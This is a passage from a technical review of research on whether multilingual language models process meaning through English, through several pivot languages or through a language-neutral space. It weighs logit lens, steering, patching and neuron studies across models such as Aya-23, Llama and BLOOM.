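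This narrower claim is close to the "concept space" of Wendler and colleagues. Schut and colleagues prefer a stronger interpretation, that the model selects the word in English. They suggest that the disagreement may come partly from the tasks, because a prompt with a single correct token makes different demands on a model than an open-ended prompt does. They also point out that a model can encode a concept in several ways and use only one of them to generate text. They used steering to test whether models select words in English.

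### Steering with English vectors

In the steering test, the experimenters added two vectors to the hidden states. One stood for the topic, such as animals, and the other kept the output in the desired language. For Dutch output, the second vector was

$$v_{\text{lang}} = h(\text{Dutch}) - h(\text{English})$$

They computed both the topic and language vectors from sets of sentences, so that one odd word would not skew the result. They set the steering strengths using five held-out words, which gave a factor of 5 for the topic and 10 for the language. They counted steering as successful if the generated sentence contained the target word and did not break down into repetition.

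English topic vectors generally worked best and were the least sensitive to the choice of layer. For the other languages, on average only 20–40% of the layers allowed successful steering. The published comparison uses the best layers for each language.

The advantage of English vectors counts against a universal space only if the model understands all the languages equally well. A model with neutral middle layers could still extract the topic more reliably from English sentences if it had seen far more English. Its English vectors would then contain less noise and steer better, even if the space were no closer to English. Topic vectors from different languages have a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and adding the language vector brings them closer still. This suggests a large shared component and a smaller one that depends on the language. Either could explain the advantage of English vectors.

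Even so, the result is harder to dismiss than the logit lens counts, because it concerns what the model writes and doesn't depend on decoding a middle layer. The team only added vectors. A more direct test would remove the English component from Aya-23's hidden states and check whether its French or Mandarin gets worse.

A separate experiment looked at facts. If the hidden state for a question about a capital city is the sum of a part for the answer and a part for the language, then blending the English and Dutch versions should preserve the answer:

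$$\alpha\, h_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, h_{\text{English}} = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + \alpha\, v_{\text{Dutch}} + (1-\alpha)\, v_{\text{English}}$$

Here $h_{\text{Dutch}}$ and $h_{\text{English}}$ are the hidden states for the two versions of the question, and $v_{\text{Dutch}}$ and $v_{\text{English}}$ are their language parts. The blends worked about as well as the equation predicts. Their accuracy generally stayed between the model's accuracies in Dutch and English, which supports a shared representation of the fact.

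All four models, including Aya-23, were most likely to answer the blended questions in English. Schut and colleagues treat this as further evidence of an English-centred space. This evidence is weak because multilingual models tend to drift into English even on ordinary prompts, and that drift may originate in the last few layers.

### Counting correct answers in any language

An experiment can show whether English is ahead of other languages, and by how much, only if it looks for all of them. Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) ran one in *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* on two models of equal size, Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models translated single words from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into each of 36 languages, for a total of 108 language pairs. Aya-23 supports Spanish and Hindi but not Telugu, and neither model officially supports 11 of the 36 target languages.

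The team started from 400 English words, a quarter each of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and used Google Translate to collect equivalents and synonyms in the other 35 languages. At each of the last ten layers they decoded a word with the logit lens and compared it with the lists for all the languages. If $O_i$ is the output of layer $i$ and $Y_t$ the set of accepted words in language $t$, the layer's score is

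$$M'(O_i) = \max_{t \neq s} M(O_i, Y_t)$$

where $M$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is the source language. A layer is correct if it produces the right concept in any language except the one the word came from. When Aya-23 or Llama-3.1 translates the Spanish "lento" (slow) into Uzbek, for example, a layer that decodes to the Vietnamese "chậm" has found the concept.

English accounted for 30.7% of the correct intermediate answers in Aya-23 and 48.5% in Llama-3.1, the largest share of any language in both models. In Aya-23, the top 15 languages together accounted for 85%, so the 14 behind English averaged just under 4% each. Bafna and colleagues conclude that the models are "undeniably English-centric" but also multilingual to some extent.

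The mix of languages in the middle layers was largely the same whatever language the model was translating into. This is evidence for the English pivot, because the mix should change with the target if models used whichever well-supported language was nearest to it. Translation into English also differed from translation into every other language. The correct English word appeared early and stayed until the end, whereas for Spanish and other well-supported languages the middle layers mostly gave the answer in some other language first. If Spanish were a pivot like English, we would expect Spanish answers to appear early too.

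However, several choices in the experiment favor English. The instruction was always in English, even when the task was to translate a Hindi word into Japanese. An English instruction could make English words more likely to appear in the middle layers and explain why English answers appear so early. Bafna and colleagues chose English because earlier work found that it gives better results, and they say other prompt languages still need to be tested.

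The word list has a similar problem. Every concept on it is one that English expresses in a single word, because the team began with English words. A Spanish word without a neat English equivalent could not get onto the list. The other languages received whatever Google Translate offered, and the number of accepted words varies widely:

| Language | Accepted words per concept |
|---|---|
| Russian, Romanian | 12.9 |
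| German | 9.8 |
| Spanish | 9.5 |
| French | 7.7 |
| English | 7.5 |
| Japanese | 6.0 |
| Greek | 2.7 |
| Chinese | 1.0 |

A Chinese answer had to match the one listed word exactly, so the experiment could easily underestimate Chinese. But German, Russian and Spanish had more accepted words than English and still ranked below it, so the uneven lists can't explain English's lead over them. Spanish did have another disadvantage, because Spanish answers didn't count in the third of pairs where the source word was Spanish, while English was never a source language.

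Words that span several tokens were probably at a disadvantage as well. The logit lens decodes one token at a time, and after each step the team appended the token chosen by the final layer, which is usually in the target language. If a middle layer starts a Korean word when the target language is Turkish, it must therefore continue that word after a Turkish token. In one example, the result was the Korean word for "animal" with a Turkish plural ending. English words often avoid this problem because many are a single token.

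The team also gives a few examples with whole sentences. In a French-to-Chinese translation of "I'm already quite nervous", a layer near the end decoded to English for "already" and "nervous", Indonesian for "quite" and Chinese for the final particle. This resembles the split between content words and function words in free writing. In a French-to-German example, the same layer decoded to a nearly complete English clause, including the function words "you must", which doesn't fit that split.

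### The translation barrier

Bafna and colleagues collected these answers mainly to explain why models write poorly in languages with little training text. Their hypothesis is that the model often finds the right concept and then fails to express it in the target language. They define the translation loss for a source word $x$ as the difference between the best intermediate layer and the last layer $L$:

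$$TL(x) = \max_{i < L} M'(O_i) - M(O_L, Y_{\text{target}})$$

The loss is 1 if some intermediate layer has the right concept but the final answer is wrong, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. (It would be −1 for a word that only the last layer gets right.) Adding up the losses and dividing by the number of wrong final answers, $d_F$, gives the translation loss proportion:

$$TLP = \frac{\sum_x TL(x)}{d_F}$$

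Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 words wrong, and for 45 of those an intermediate layer had the right concept. If no word is right only in the final output, the proportion is 75%, and the other 25% are errors where no intermediate layer had the right concept.

| Source language | Aya-23: concept found in some layer | Aya-23: TLP | Llama-3.1: TLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 84.6% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
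| Hindi | 76.1% | 59.6% | 58.2% |
| Telugu | 25.3% | 17.5% | 52.1% |

Translation failure caused more than half of the errors in 65% of Aya-23's language pairs and 78% of Llama-3.1's. Aya-23's figure is lower mostly because it handles Telugu so poorly that it seldom finds a correct concept to mistranslate. Excluding pairs with Telugu as the source and pairs with English as the target, translation failure caused most errors in all of Aya-23's pairs and 90% of Llama-3.1's. Its share of errors was highest for Spanish to Catalan in Aya-23 (82.3%) and Spanish to Marathi in Llama-3.1 (91.1%). In a smaller test on four pairs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 found the concept about as often as the 8-billion-parameter version and expressed it correctly more often, but translation failure still caused a high proportion of its errors.

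The measure probably exaggerates the barrier somewhat, because a match at any intermediate layer in any of 35 languages counts, while the final layer is checked once, in one language. The two stages are also not fully separate, since success at the first varies with the target language. With Spanish as the source, Aya-23 found the concept 32.9 percentage points more often when the target was English than when it was Amharic.

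The translation barrier is good evidence that a model can represent the right concept in a language other than the target and fail to translate it, as one would expect if the model used a pivot. It is less useful for identifying the pivot language, because the formula counts English and Vietnamese answers the same. A model that worked through five languages, or through a neutral space that happened to decode into various languages, could produce the same values.

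### An English signal one layer before the content

Both of these groups relied heavily on the logit lens. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Shenbin Qian and Yves Scherrer used activation patching to find out when a hidden state begins to determine the output's language and when it begins to determine its content. They studied Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5, which is made by the Chinese company Alibaba. None of the three is a balanced model, so the results show what an English default looks like in the kind of model where one would most expect it.

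They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction but badly in another, for example well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They then copied the hidden state of the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. To separate language from content, they repeated the experiment with two states that don't contain the sentence's content: one from a different sentence and one averaged over many sentences.

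In Gemma 3, patching had little effect before layer 15, and the output switched to English between layers 15 and 16. Qian and Scherrer measured how much patching raised the output's similarity to the correct English translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gain was 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16. Patching in a state from the wrong sentence produced almost the same gains, 7.8 and 28.5, so at these layers the copied state carried the language and nothing specific to the sentence. At layer 17, a state from the right sentence produced a larger gain than one from the wrong sentence, 36.1 points compared with 31.8.

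A multiple-choice reading test placed the content at the same layer. With the matching state, accuracy rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With a state from another question it stayed near 25%, the level of guessing. The other two models followed the same order:

| Model | Layers in total | Switch to English | Content | Closely related target languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
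| Qwen3.5 (9B) | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The last column shows when patching begins to separate languages such as Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, or Ukrainian and Russian. The steps are less distinct in Llama 3.1 because the switch to English happens gradually over layers 10 to 13.

In all six of the language contrasts behind the switch to English, the copied state came from a prompt that asked for English. Patching therefore shows that a request for English takes effect early. Calling this early signal a "default" goes a little further, because a default should be present without a request. The comparison with other languages is the stronger argument. When the copied state came from a prompt that asked for Chinese, Hindi or Russian, the switch mostly happened at layers 22 to 24 and affected fewer sentences. With Chinese in place of Khmer, it reached 44%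 of sentences, compared with 68–94% for English.

However, English is not alone in the early group. Qian and Scherrer describe the group as English and other high-resource languages in Latin script, though the only other such language in their design is apparently German. This fits earlier patching experiments on Llama-2 by Dumas and colleagues, where a request for Italian also took effect before the content did. The early signal may therefore reflect a preference for large European languages, of which English is the largest, more than for English itself. But German is the target in only one contrast, which is too little evidence to decide this.

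The English signal in Gemma 3 also does not reduce to a few identifiable features. Qian and Scherrer used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a hidden state into a small number of parts meant to be interpretable, and manipulated the parts associated with each language. This left the share of English outputs at 0–5%, while patching or adding whole vectors raised it to 76–97%. Testing the pivot by deleting English from a balanced model's hidden states will probably require removing a whole direction.

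### How large a share makes a pivot

In free writing, English equivalents were only five percentage points less common in Aya-23 than in Llama-3.1 (50% against 55%), but in word translation, the English share of correct intermediate answers was almost 18 points lower. The free-writing comparison used larger models and a different task, which may fully explain why the gaps differ. But the two experiments also measure different things. Schut and colleagues measure whether English is present, while Bafna and colleagues measure its share among all the languages present. If multilingual training adds other languages to the middle layers without displacing English, English's share would fall a lot, but its presence would hardly change.

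English accounts for 31% of the correct intermediate answers. That is a plurality, but it would be odd to call English the single pivot when more than two-thirds of those answers are in other languages. However, the 31% is a share of layer outputs, not of words, and one word can decode to Vietnamese at one layer and to English at the next. The share of words that decode to English at some layer could be much higher. A strict pivot account depends on that share, which Bafna and colleagues do not report.

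The evidence better supports the claim that English comes first than the claim that models think in English. English leads in Aya-23 even when the comparison includes 35 other languages, and the lead is too large for the synonym lists alone to explain, although the English instruction may account for some of it. The stronger claim, that models make key decisions in English whatever the input and output languages, rests mainly on a count that could detect only English and on steering results that a language-neutral space might also produce.

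## The case that several languages serve as pivots

Bafna and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the correct intermediate answers in Aya-23 were in languages other than English. If English is the pivot, these answers are a side effect. On the competing view, they are part of the main computation, because a balanced model has several pivots and uses whichever strong language is closest to the input or output language. The best evidence for this view comes from models with only two strong languages, where there are few possible pivots to tell apart.

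### A Japanese word between French and Chinese

Zhong and colleagues used the logit lens to find the most probable token from layer 20 onwards as models translated the French "préparation" into the Chinese 准备. Before the Chinese word appeared, LLM-jp-3 decoded to the Japanese 準備 and Llama-2 to "prepar". Swallow, a version of Llama-2 that its developers trained further on mostly Japanese text, decoded to both.

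Japanese is neither the source nor the target language here, so 準備 fits the definition of a pivot. But a hidden state that represents the concept of preparation, in any language or none, might decode to 準備 only because the vocabulary has no whole token for the Chinese word. The Chinese answer instead begins with the byte 0xE5, the first of the three bytes that encode 准. Tokenizers fall back on bytes for characters that have no token of their own, and about 4,000 characters begin with 0xE5, so this token carries hardly any meaning.

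Moreover, 準備 is also a Chinese spelling, in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. LLM-jp-3 presumably learned the token mainly from Japanese text, but one cannot tell from the token alone whether the model is passing through Japanese or has already reached Chinese in a different script. Another of their examples avoids this problem because LLM-jp-3 goes from the French "musique" to the Chinese 音乐 through 音楽, which is only a Japanese spelling.

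### Scoring whole words

To go beyond single examples, Zhong and colleagues collected 166 words in Japanese and Chinese from a database that compares the vocabulary of the two languages. They kept only pairs with the same meaning and different written forms, had GPT-4 translate the words into English and French, and corrected the mistakes. They then chose two models for each of four languages, one trained from scratch on that language and English, the other adapted from an existing model:

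| Language | Trained from scratch | Adapted from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | LLM-jp-3 (13B) | Swallow (13B), from Llama-2 |
| Chinese | Baichuan2 (13B) | ChineseLLaMA2 (13B), from Llama-2 |
| French | Lucie (7B) | Claire-Mistral (7B), from Mistral |
| Arabic | Jais (6.7B) | SambaLingo-Arabic (7B), from Llama-2 |

Many of the words take several tokens. If a word $w$ consists of the tokens $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, its probability at layer $j$ is

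$$P_j(w) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P_{\text{lens}}\left(x_k \mid h^{(j)}(\text{prompt}, x_1, \ldots, x_{k-1})\right)$$

The experimenter reads the first token's probability from the lens, appends that token to the prompt, runs the model again to read the second token's probability, and so on. The word's score is the product of these probabilities, so a two-token word with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 scores 0.54.

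This guards against words that merely start alike, but it also tends to give lower scores to words that need more tokens, because every factor is at most 1. Four tokens at 0.6 each give 0.13. The later factors also measure something slightly different from the first, because a model given the first half of a Japanese word may complete it in Japanese even if it had no tendency to start it. Some word pairs still share a character, as 音楽 and 音乐 do, and the first factor can then be identical for both languages.

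### Filling gaps in one language

The cloze task used one language throughout. GPT-4 wrote a description of each word, such as "the art of sound that can be heard" for music, and the model had to supply the word after two solved examples.

Llama-2's middle layers favoured the English word, as in earlier work. In the adapted models, the language of the further training appeared in the early layers, but most of these models still relied mainly on English. The models trained from scratch mostly favoured their own specialised language from early on and gave English very little probability. Arabic words scored lower than expected in the Arabic models. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 translations that they could not check.

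This is good evidence against a universal English pivot, because a model that had to pass through English would do so here too. But the language in the middle layers was also the language of the prompt and the answer, so the result is not yet evidence for a Japanese or Chinese pivot.

Lucie is the exception among the models trained from scratch. It sometimes gave the English word a higher probability than the French one, although its training text contains nearly as much French as English. Zhong and colleagues suspect that the word list caused this, because some of the English words are also French words with a similar meaning. That is plausible, but they did not rerun the test without those words, so Lucie may still use English as a pivot. Shared characters could similarly make Japanese look like a stronger pivot than it is when a model produces Chinese.

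### The translation grid and the cascade

For the translation task, Zhong and colleagues used every pairing of English, French, Chinese and Japanese as source and target languages, with four solved examples before each word. In the resulting 4-by-4 grid, the diagonal cells are repetition tasks because the source and target languages are the same.

In LLM-jp-3, the Japanese word was more probable in the later middle layers when the target language was more similar to Japanese, and in the earlier middle layers when the source language was. This is the "probabilistic cascade" from a source-like language to a target-like one. Baichuan2 showed the same pattern with Chinese in place of Japanese. Swallow used English and Japanese together throughout, while LLM-jp-3 tended more towards using one at a time.

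Most of the grid can't be used to distinguish between the two candidates. When the model translates from English into Japanese, for example, a rise in Japanese is just the answer emerging. English and Japanese compete purely as pivots in only two of the twelve translation cells, French to Chinese and Chinese to French, because neither is the source or the target there. In these cells, the cascade predicts that English will come before Japanese in one direction and after it in the other.

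An earlier version of the study, *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), concentrated on English and Japanese. It compared Llama-2, Swallow and LLM-jp-v2.0, which preceded LLM-jp-3 and was trained on equal amounts of the two languages. In LLM-jp-v2.0, Japanese was considerably more probable than English when the output was Chinese, but less probable than English when the output was French. In Llama-2, the probability of Japanese was negligible in every task.

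Swallow was an exception to the rule in translation. Its middle layers gave Japanese more probability when it translated Chinese into French than when it translated French into Chinese. Zhong and colleagues speculate that its training text contained French–Chinese word pairs, which they consider hard to verify. The cascade suggests a simpler explanation, that a Chinese source also activates Japanese, as a Chinese target does. But if resemblance to either the source or the target language can explain the result, only the order of the two pivots still tests the theory. The published evidence for that order consists of curves with no summary statistic.

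The models also differ in more than the balance of their training text. LLM-jp-v2.0 was trained on 300 billion tokens, compared with Llama-2's two trillion, and on less than a tenth as much English. Its vocabulary is also larger, at 96,867 tokens to Llama-2's 32,000, which probably leaves room for many more whole Japanese words and raises their scores under the product rule. Swallow and Llama-2 are the closest pair, because Swallow is Llama-2 trained on a further 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. That was enough for Japanese to appear beside English, although Swallow's developers also enlarged the vocabulary, to 43,176 tokens.

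### Whether the latent language affects the answer

Zhong and colleagues also asked whether the middle layers reflect the culture associated with the language they use. They wrote 49 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as what its highest mountain or official language is. They first asked each question about the United States in English and about Japan in Japanese, naming the country each time, and recorded both answers. They then replaced the country's name with "our country" and tracked the two recorded answers through the layers. The Chinese, French and Arabic versions used China, France and Saudi Arabia.

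When the question was in English, all three models in the Japanese comparison favoured the American answer. When it was in Japanese, Llama-2 favoured the American answer through most of the middle layers and switched to the Japanese one only near the end, sometimes too late. For example, when asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 had "Japanese" as a candidate but finally answered "English". Swallow and LLM-jp-3 reached "Japanese" much earlier.

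This could matter in practice, since a person who asks in Japanese usually doesn't mention living in Japan. However, the two answers the test records differ in both language and content. The test doesn't count the English name for Mount Fuji or the Japanese name for an American mountain, so it can't distinguish a model that works in English from one that defaults to an American context.

If a model works best in one latent language, disturbing that language should make its answers worse. Ozaki, Hiraoka and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Need to Think in One Language?* (2025), using small versions of LLM-jp-3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 (one to two billion parameters). Before each question, they placed passages about Japanese, English-speaking or Chinese-speaking culture, which filled 20% to 100% of the space available for the prompt. The tasks were translation and questions about countries,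 with 2,000 questions for each language or language pair.

To measure consistency, they used the logit lens to find the most probable language $v^*_l$ at each layer $l$ in the second half of the model. For each candidate language $v$, they then computed

$$\text{Score}(v) = \frac{\sum_l (P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v})\, KL_{l,l+1}\, \mathbb{1}[v^*_{l+1} \neq v]}{\sum_l (P_{l,v} + P_{l+1,v})\, \mathbb{1}[v^*_{l+1} \neq v]}$$

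Here $P_{l,v}$ is the probability of language $v$ at layer $l$, and $KL_{l,l+1}$ measures how much the decoded distribution changes from one layer to the next. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ restricts the sum to steps after which another language leads. The language with the lowest score counts as the latent language, and a low score means that the model keeps to it. (Oddly, the formula gives zero divided by zero for a language that leads at every layer, which would be perfect consistency.)

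One set of results for LLM-jp-3, with English questions after Japanese passages, shows a change of latent language:

| Share of the space filled | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent language | Japanese | Japanese | English | English | English |
| Consistency score (lower is steadier) | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Correct answers | 15% | 11% | 10% | 15% | 13% |

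The latent language changed and the inconsistency score more than doubled, but accuracy barely changed. Results varied for other combinations. If inconsistency reduces accuracy, the score and accuracy should have a correlation near −1. For questions about countries, the correlations ranged from −0.97 to 0.21 in LLM-jp-3, while in Gemma 3 they were strongly positive on English questions, between 0.85 and 0.98. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that a consistent latent language is not always necessary, because the models adjust to the target language near the final layers.

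The conclusion is reasonable, but the test is weak. Each correlation is based on five data points, and longer passages could lower both accuracy and consistency without one causing the other. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 also answered at most 2% of the Japanese and Chinese questions about countries correctly, so their accuracy on these could hardly fall further. At most, the experiment removes one objection to multiple pivots, that a model must become less accurate when it changes its latent language.

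### From two strong languages to twenty-three

In a model with two strong languages, "the closest strong language" is simply the closer of the two. The hypothesis is much harder to satisfy in a model like Aya-23, which supports 23 languages. When the model produces Spanish, for example, Portuguese, Italian and French should all be better pivots than English.

In *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, Katharina Trinley, Toshiki Nakai and colleagues tested Aya-23-8B on 54 translation tasks involving 13 languages, with five solved examples in each prompt. Two of the languages, Estonian and Finnish, are not among the 23 languages Aya-23 covers. They compared the model with Llama 3.1 and Chinese-LLaMA-2, a Llama-2 model adapted to Chinese.

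When Aya-23 translated from English into Chinese, several languages became active in layers 20 to 27, including Japanese. In Llama 3.1, English was the most active language until the last layers, and few other languages appeared. Trinley and colleagues interpret the Japanese activity in Aya-23 as a sign that the model draws on related languages. English was still the most active language in Aya-23, but it was also the source language, so its activity may partly come from the prompt.

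A broader comparison used the area under each language's probability curve, which adds up its probability across the layers. Aya-23 differed significantly from Llama 3.1 in 8 of the 13 languages, and from Chinese-LLaMA-2 in 8. Across all three models, a language's area changed significantly in 12 of 13 cases when that language was the output, but in only 7 when it was the input.

Trinley and colleagues conclude that the output language influences the internal representations more than the input language does. This is less surprising than it sounds, because any model that translates correctly must give the output language a high probability at the end, and that alone will raise the area if it includes the final layers. The test also measures only each language's effect on its own curve, so the counts of 12 and 7 do not show whether a Chinese target raises the curve for Japanese.

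Bayazit and colleagues used a different kind of probe on Apertus-8B, a model with many languages, comparing the positions of hidden states instead of decoding them into words. They also found pivots other than English, which made up almost all of the model's pivots. This fits the view that several languages serve as pivots, but it doesn't show that the pivot is related to the language being processed.

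### Neurons that Chinese and Japanese share

If related languages help each other inside Aya-23, they may also share neurons, the units of the feedforward network in each layer. To look for shared neurons, Trinley and colleagues took French and Chinese sentences and replaced 25%, 50% or 75% of the words with English, Spanish, Italian, Japanese or Korean ones. For each of the ten language pairs, they identified the 1,000 neurons whose activity best distinguished the mixed text from other text.

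Most of these neurons were in layers 27 to 31, with a sharp peak in the last layer. This would fit a model that keeps its middle layers free of any particular language and settles on one at the end. But Trinley and colleagues point out that the procedure separates mixed from unmixed text, so the neurons it finds are better described as "code-mixing neurons" than as language neurons.

The neurons also don't clearly follow the relationships between languages. Combinations based on Chinese shared about 332 of these neurons on average, compared with 138 for combinations based on French. But when the team selected neurons by how often they were active, the French combinations overlapped more in 28 of Aya-23's 32 layers. The average difference was only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The French combinations also overlapped more in Chinese-LLaMA-2.

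A more careful search for shared neurons came a year later. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares the full range of a neuron's activity in seven languages. For each neuron, the overlap between languages $k$ and $k'$ is the area that their two activity distributions have in common:

$$S[k, k'] = \int \min\left(p^{k}(v),\, p^{k'}(v)\right) dv$$

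For each neuron, the method splits the seven languages into two groups that overlap as little as possible and assigns the neuron to the smaller group. It keeps only the neurons with the clearest splits. In Aya-23-8B, the largest shared group was Chinese and Japanese, with 355 neurons, followed by French–Spanish and Indonesian–Vietnamese.

These neurons matter to the model's performance. When the experimenters replaced the activity of neurons specific to Chinese alone with its average in other languages, Aya-23's prediction error on Chinese text (the negative log-probability of the correct token) rose by only 0.25. When they also replaced the activity of neurons that Chinese shares with other languages, the error rose by 2.36, and most of the added damage to other languages was in Japanese.

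However, Chinese and Japanese also formed the largest shared group in Llama-3.1-8B, with 232 neurons. Only about 8% of that model's training text was multilingual, and its middle layers decode mainly to English. Shared Chinese–Japanese neurons can therefore arise without balanced training and are compatible with an English pivot. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* attributes them to the characters the two languages share.

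### Kinship or shared characters

Much of the case for several pivots depends on one pair of languages, Chinese and Japanese. They are not related by descent but share characters and vocabulary through borrowing, and this overlap can mislead a method that identifies languages by their tokens.

Other researchers have avoided analyses that require separating Japanese from Chinese, because the overlap makes their tokens hard to distinguish reliably. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026), a study of Japanese reasoning models, sorts logit lens tokens only into English and non-English. Ozaki and colleagues left out translation between Japanese and Chinese.

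Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by choosing words with different written forms. Trinley and colleagues used a dataset designed to keep overlap low, though they acknowledge that some probably remains. Their comparison suggests that the remaining overlap might matter, because Japanese also appeared in Chinese-LLaMA-2 during translation from English into Chinese and stayed stable through the final layers. That model was adapted to Chinese, and Japanese is not among its supported languages, so it is unlikely to have a strong Japanese pivot.

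Different spelling does not completely remove the problem. Words such as 音楽 and 音乐 mean the same thing, so their tokens may have similar rows in the unembedding. A hidden state that points towards the Chinese word would then also give the Japanese word a fairly high score, even if the model never used Japanese as a step. Baichuan2's cascade runs through Chinese, and many simplified characters do not exist in Japanese, so its results help answer the narrower objection about traditional characters but not this one.

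Related languages with different scripts would make a better test. Aya-23 supports pairs such as Polish and Ukrainian, or Arabic and Hebrew. If Polish words appeared in the intermediate layers more often when the model generated Ukrainian than when it generated Korean, shared characters could not be the reason.

### Whether the target language selects the pivot

The findings conflict most directly on whether changing only the target language changes the intermediate languages. According to Zhong and colleagues, more Japanese appears in the later middle layers when the target language is closer to Japanese. But Bafna and colleagues found that the mix of intermediate languages in Aya-23 and Llama-3.1 looked much the same for every target language until about the last four layers.

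Differences in which layers the two groups examined can't explain much of the conflict in Aya-23. Bafna and colleagues tracked only the last ten layers, which in Aya-23-8B are layers 23 to 32, so they could have missed an early phase that depends on the source language. But they report that including earlier layers gave similar results, and the layers they tracked are late enough to show an influence of the target language. Those layers also include most of the range, layers 20 to 27, in which Trinley and colleagues saw Japanese before the switch to the target language.

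The target language's influence also appears late in Gemma 3, which is not a balanced model. *Language Defaults Before Content* reports that when the model translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic characters received only 5–10% of the probability through layer 23 of 34, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 33. When it translated into Chinese, the probability of Chinese characters also began to rise at layer 24. This probability includes characters that Japanese shares with Chinese, so a strong pivot through them should have raised it earlier.

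The difference in prompts may explain more. Bafna and colleagues named the target language in an English instruction and gave no solved examples, while the other two groups gave four or five, each with a word in the target language. A prompt that contains several Chinese words could activate Chinese characters, and with them Japanese ones, well before the model writes its answer. Nobody has run both kinds of prompt on the same model and compared the languages in its middle layers.

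It is also possible that the findings for Aya-23 do not conflict at all. Let $\bar{P}_j(\text{ja} \mid t)$ be the average probability of the Japanese word at layer $j$ when the target is $t$ and Japanese is not the source. If the target selects the pivot, then

$$\bar{P}_j(\text{ja} \mid \text{Chinese}) > \bar{P}_j(\text{ja} \mid \text{German})$$

should hold in the middle layers. Trinley and colleagues show Japanese on the way to Chinese, but they do not report this comparison. If Japanese is just as active on the way to German, it belongs to a fixed mix of well-supported languages, as Bafna and colleagues describe. For now, the evidence that the target selects the pivot comes from models with two strong languages, above all from the contrast between French and Chinese output in LLM-jp.

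## The case that the middle layers are language-neutral

Bafna and colleagues found a similar mix of intermediate languages in Aya-23 regardless of the target language. One explanation is that the mix is a by-product of the logit lens. The middle layers may represent a meaning without the words of any language, and the lens returns whichever words lie closest to that representation. If so, a Vietnamese word that appears in the middle layers during a translation into Uzbek is not a step in the translation.

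Researchers can test whether the middle layers are language-neutral without decoding the hidden states. If the layers are neutral, a hidden state from a Polish prompt should help the model write a Russian word as much as one from an English prompt does. An experiment on EuroLLM comes close to this test and provides the best evidence for neutrality. The evidence from BLOOM is older and depends more on the lens.

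### Recalling facts in BLOOM and Llama-2

Wang and colleagues studied why a model may answer a factual question correctly in English but wrongly in Chinese. They assembled 2,619 facts in 17 languages, covering 20 relations such as a country's capital or a person's occupation. They phrased each fact as a question followed by "The answer is:", so that the model would write the answer next. They tested BLOOM-560M, the smallest BLOOM model, and Llama-2-7B on whichever of the 17 languages each model supports. At every layer, they used the logit lens to rank the correct answer, both in the language of the question and in English, among all tokens.

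| | BLOOM-560M | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in total | 24 | 32 |
| Languages tested | 7 | 12 |
| Layers where both answers climb | 15–19 | 12–28 |
| Languages of the decoded tokens | mixed, mostly in Latin script | mostly English |
| Correct final answers | 43.2% | 71.5% |

In both models, the two answers rise in the ranking together until the English answer falls back and the answer in the question's language keeps rising. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the point where the model moves from a common concept space into the language of the answer. The separation is probably less clear than it appears in the averages, because many answers are names with the same spelling in several languages. "Ottawa" is correct in both English and French, so the two ranks can't differ for that question.

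They also compared the hidden states directly. For the same fact in two languages, the cosine similarity peaked at around 0.8 in the middle layers and fell towards the end, even for pairs as different as English and Arabic. Since every prompt ends with a version of "The answer is:", some of this similarity could come from the wording. They therefore also compared questions across languages that had the same relation but different answers (the capitals of Canada and Spain), and questions across languages that had different relations.

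In both models, representations of questions about different relations diverged around layer 9. In BLOOM, representations of questions with different answers began to diverge at layer 15, while those of the same fact in two languages stayed similar until layer 19. The middle layers therefore seem to represent first what the question asks and then the answer, in a form that the languages share.

This is good evidence of a shared space but not of a neutral one, because Llama-2 produced the same pattern and its middle layers lean towards English. The argument that BLOOM's space is neutral depends instead on the languages of the decoded tokens.

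### The German in BLOOM's middle layers

Wang and colleagues ran the ten most probable tokens at each layer through fastText, a program that guesses the language of a text, and dropped guesses with a confidence below 0.5. For questions in Chinese, the tokens in Llama-2's middle-to-upper layers were mostly English, while those in BLOOM were a mixture of English, French, Spanish, German and other languages. BLOOM's mixture looked similar whatever the language of the question. This mixture is the team's main evidence that the concept space is not tied to any one language.

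The German labels are suspect because BigScience did not include German in BLOOM's training data. Many tokens are short fragments that occur in several European languages, so fastText probably mislabelled some of them. If so, some of the English, French and Spanish labels may be wrong too.

However, labelling error may not account for all of the German. Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, identified the 2,000 neurons in a 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM whose activity best indicated German text. When they fixed those neurons at their typical values for German, 86 of 100 generated texts were in German, compared with none before. The same procedure gave 97% for Japanese, which the developers also left out. BLOOM must therefore have picked up some of both languages by accident. In addition, more than a third of the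 facts Wang and colleagues tested have a language name as the answer, so a word like "Deutsch" could sometimes be a sensible candidate.

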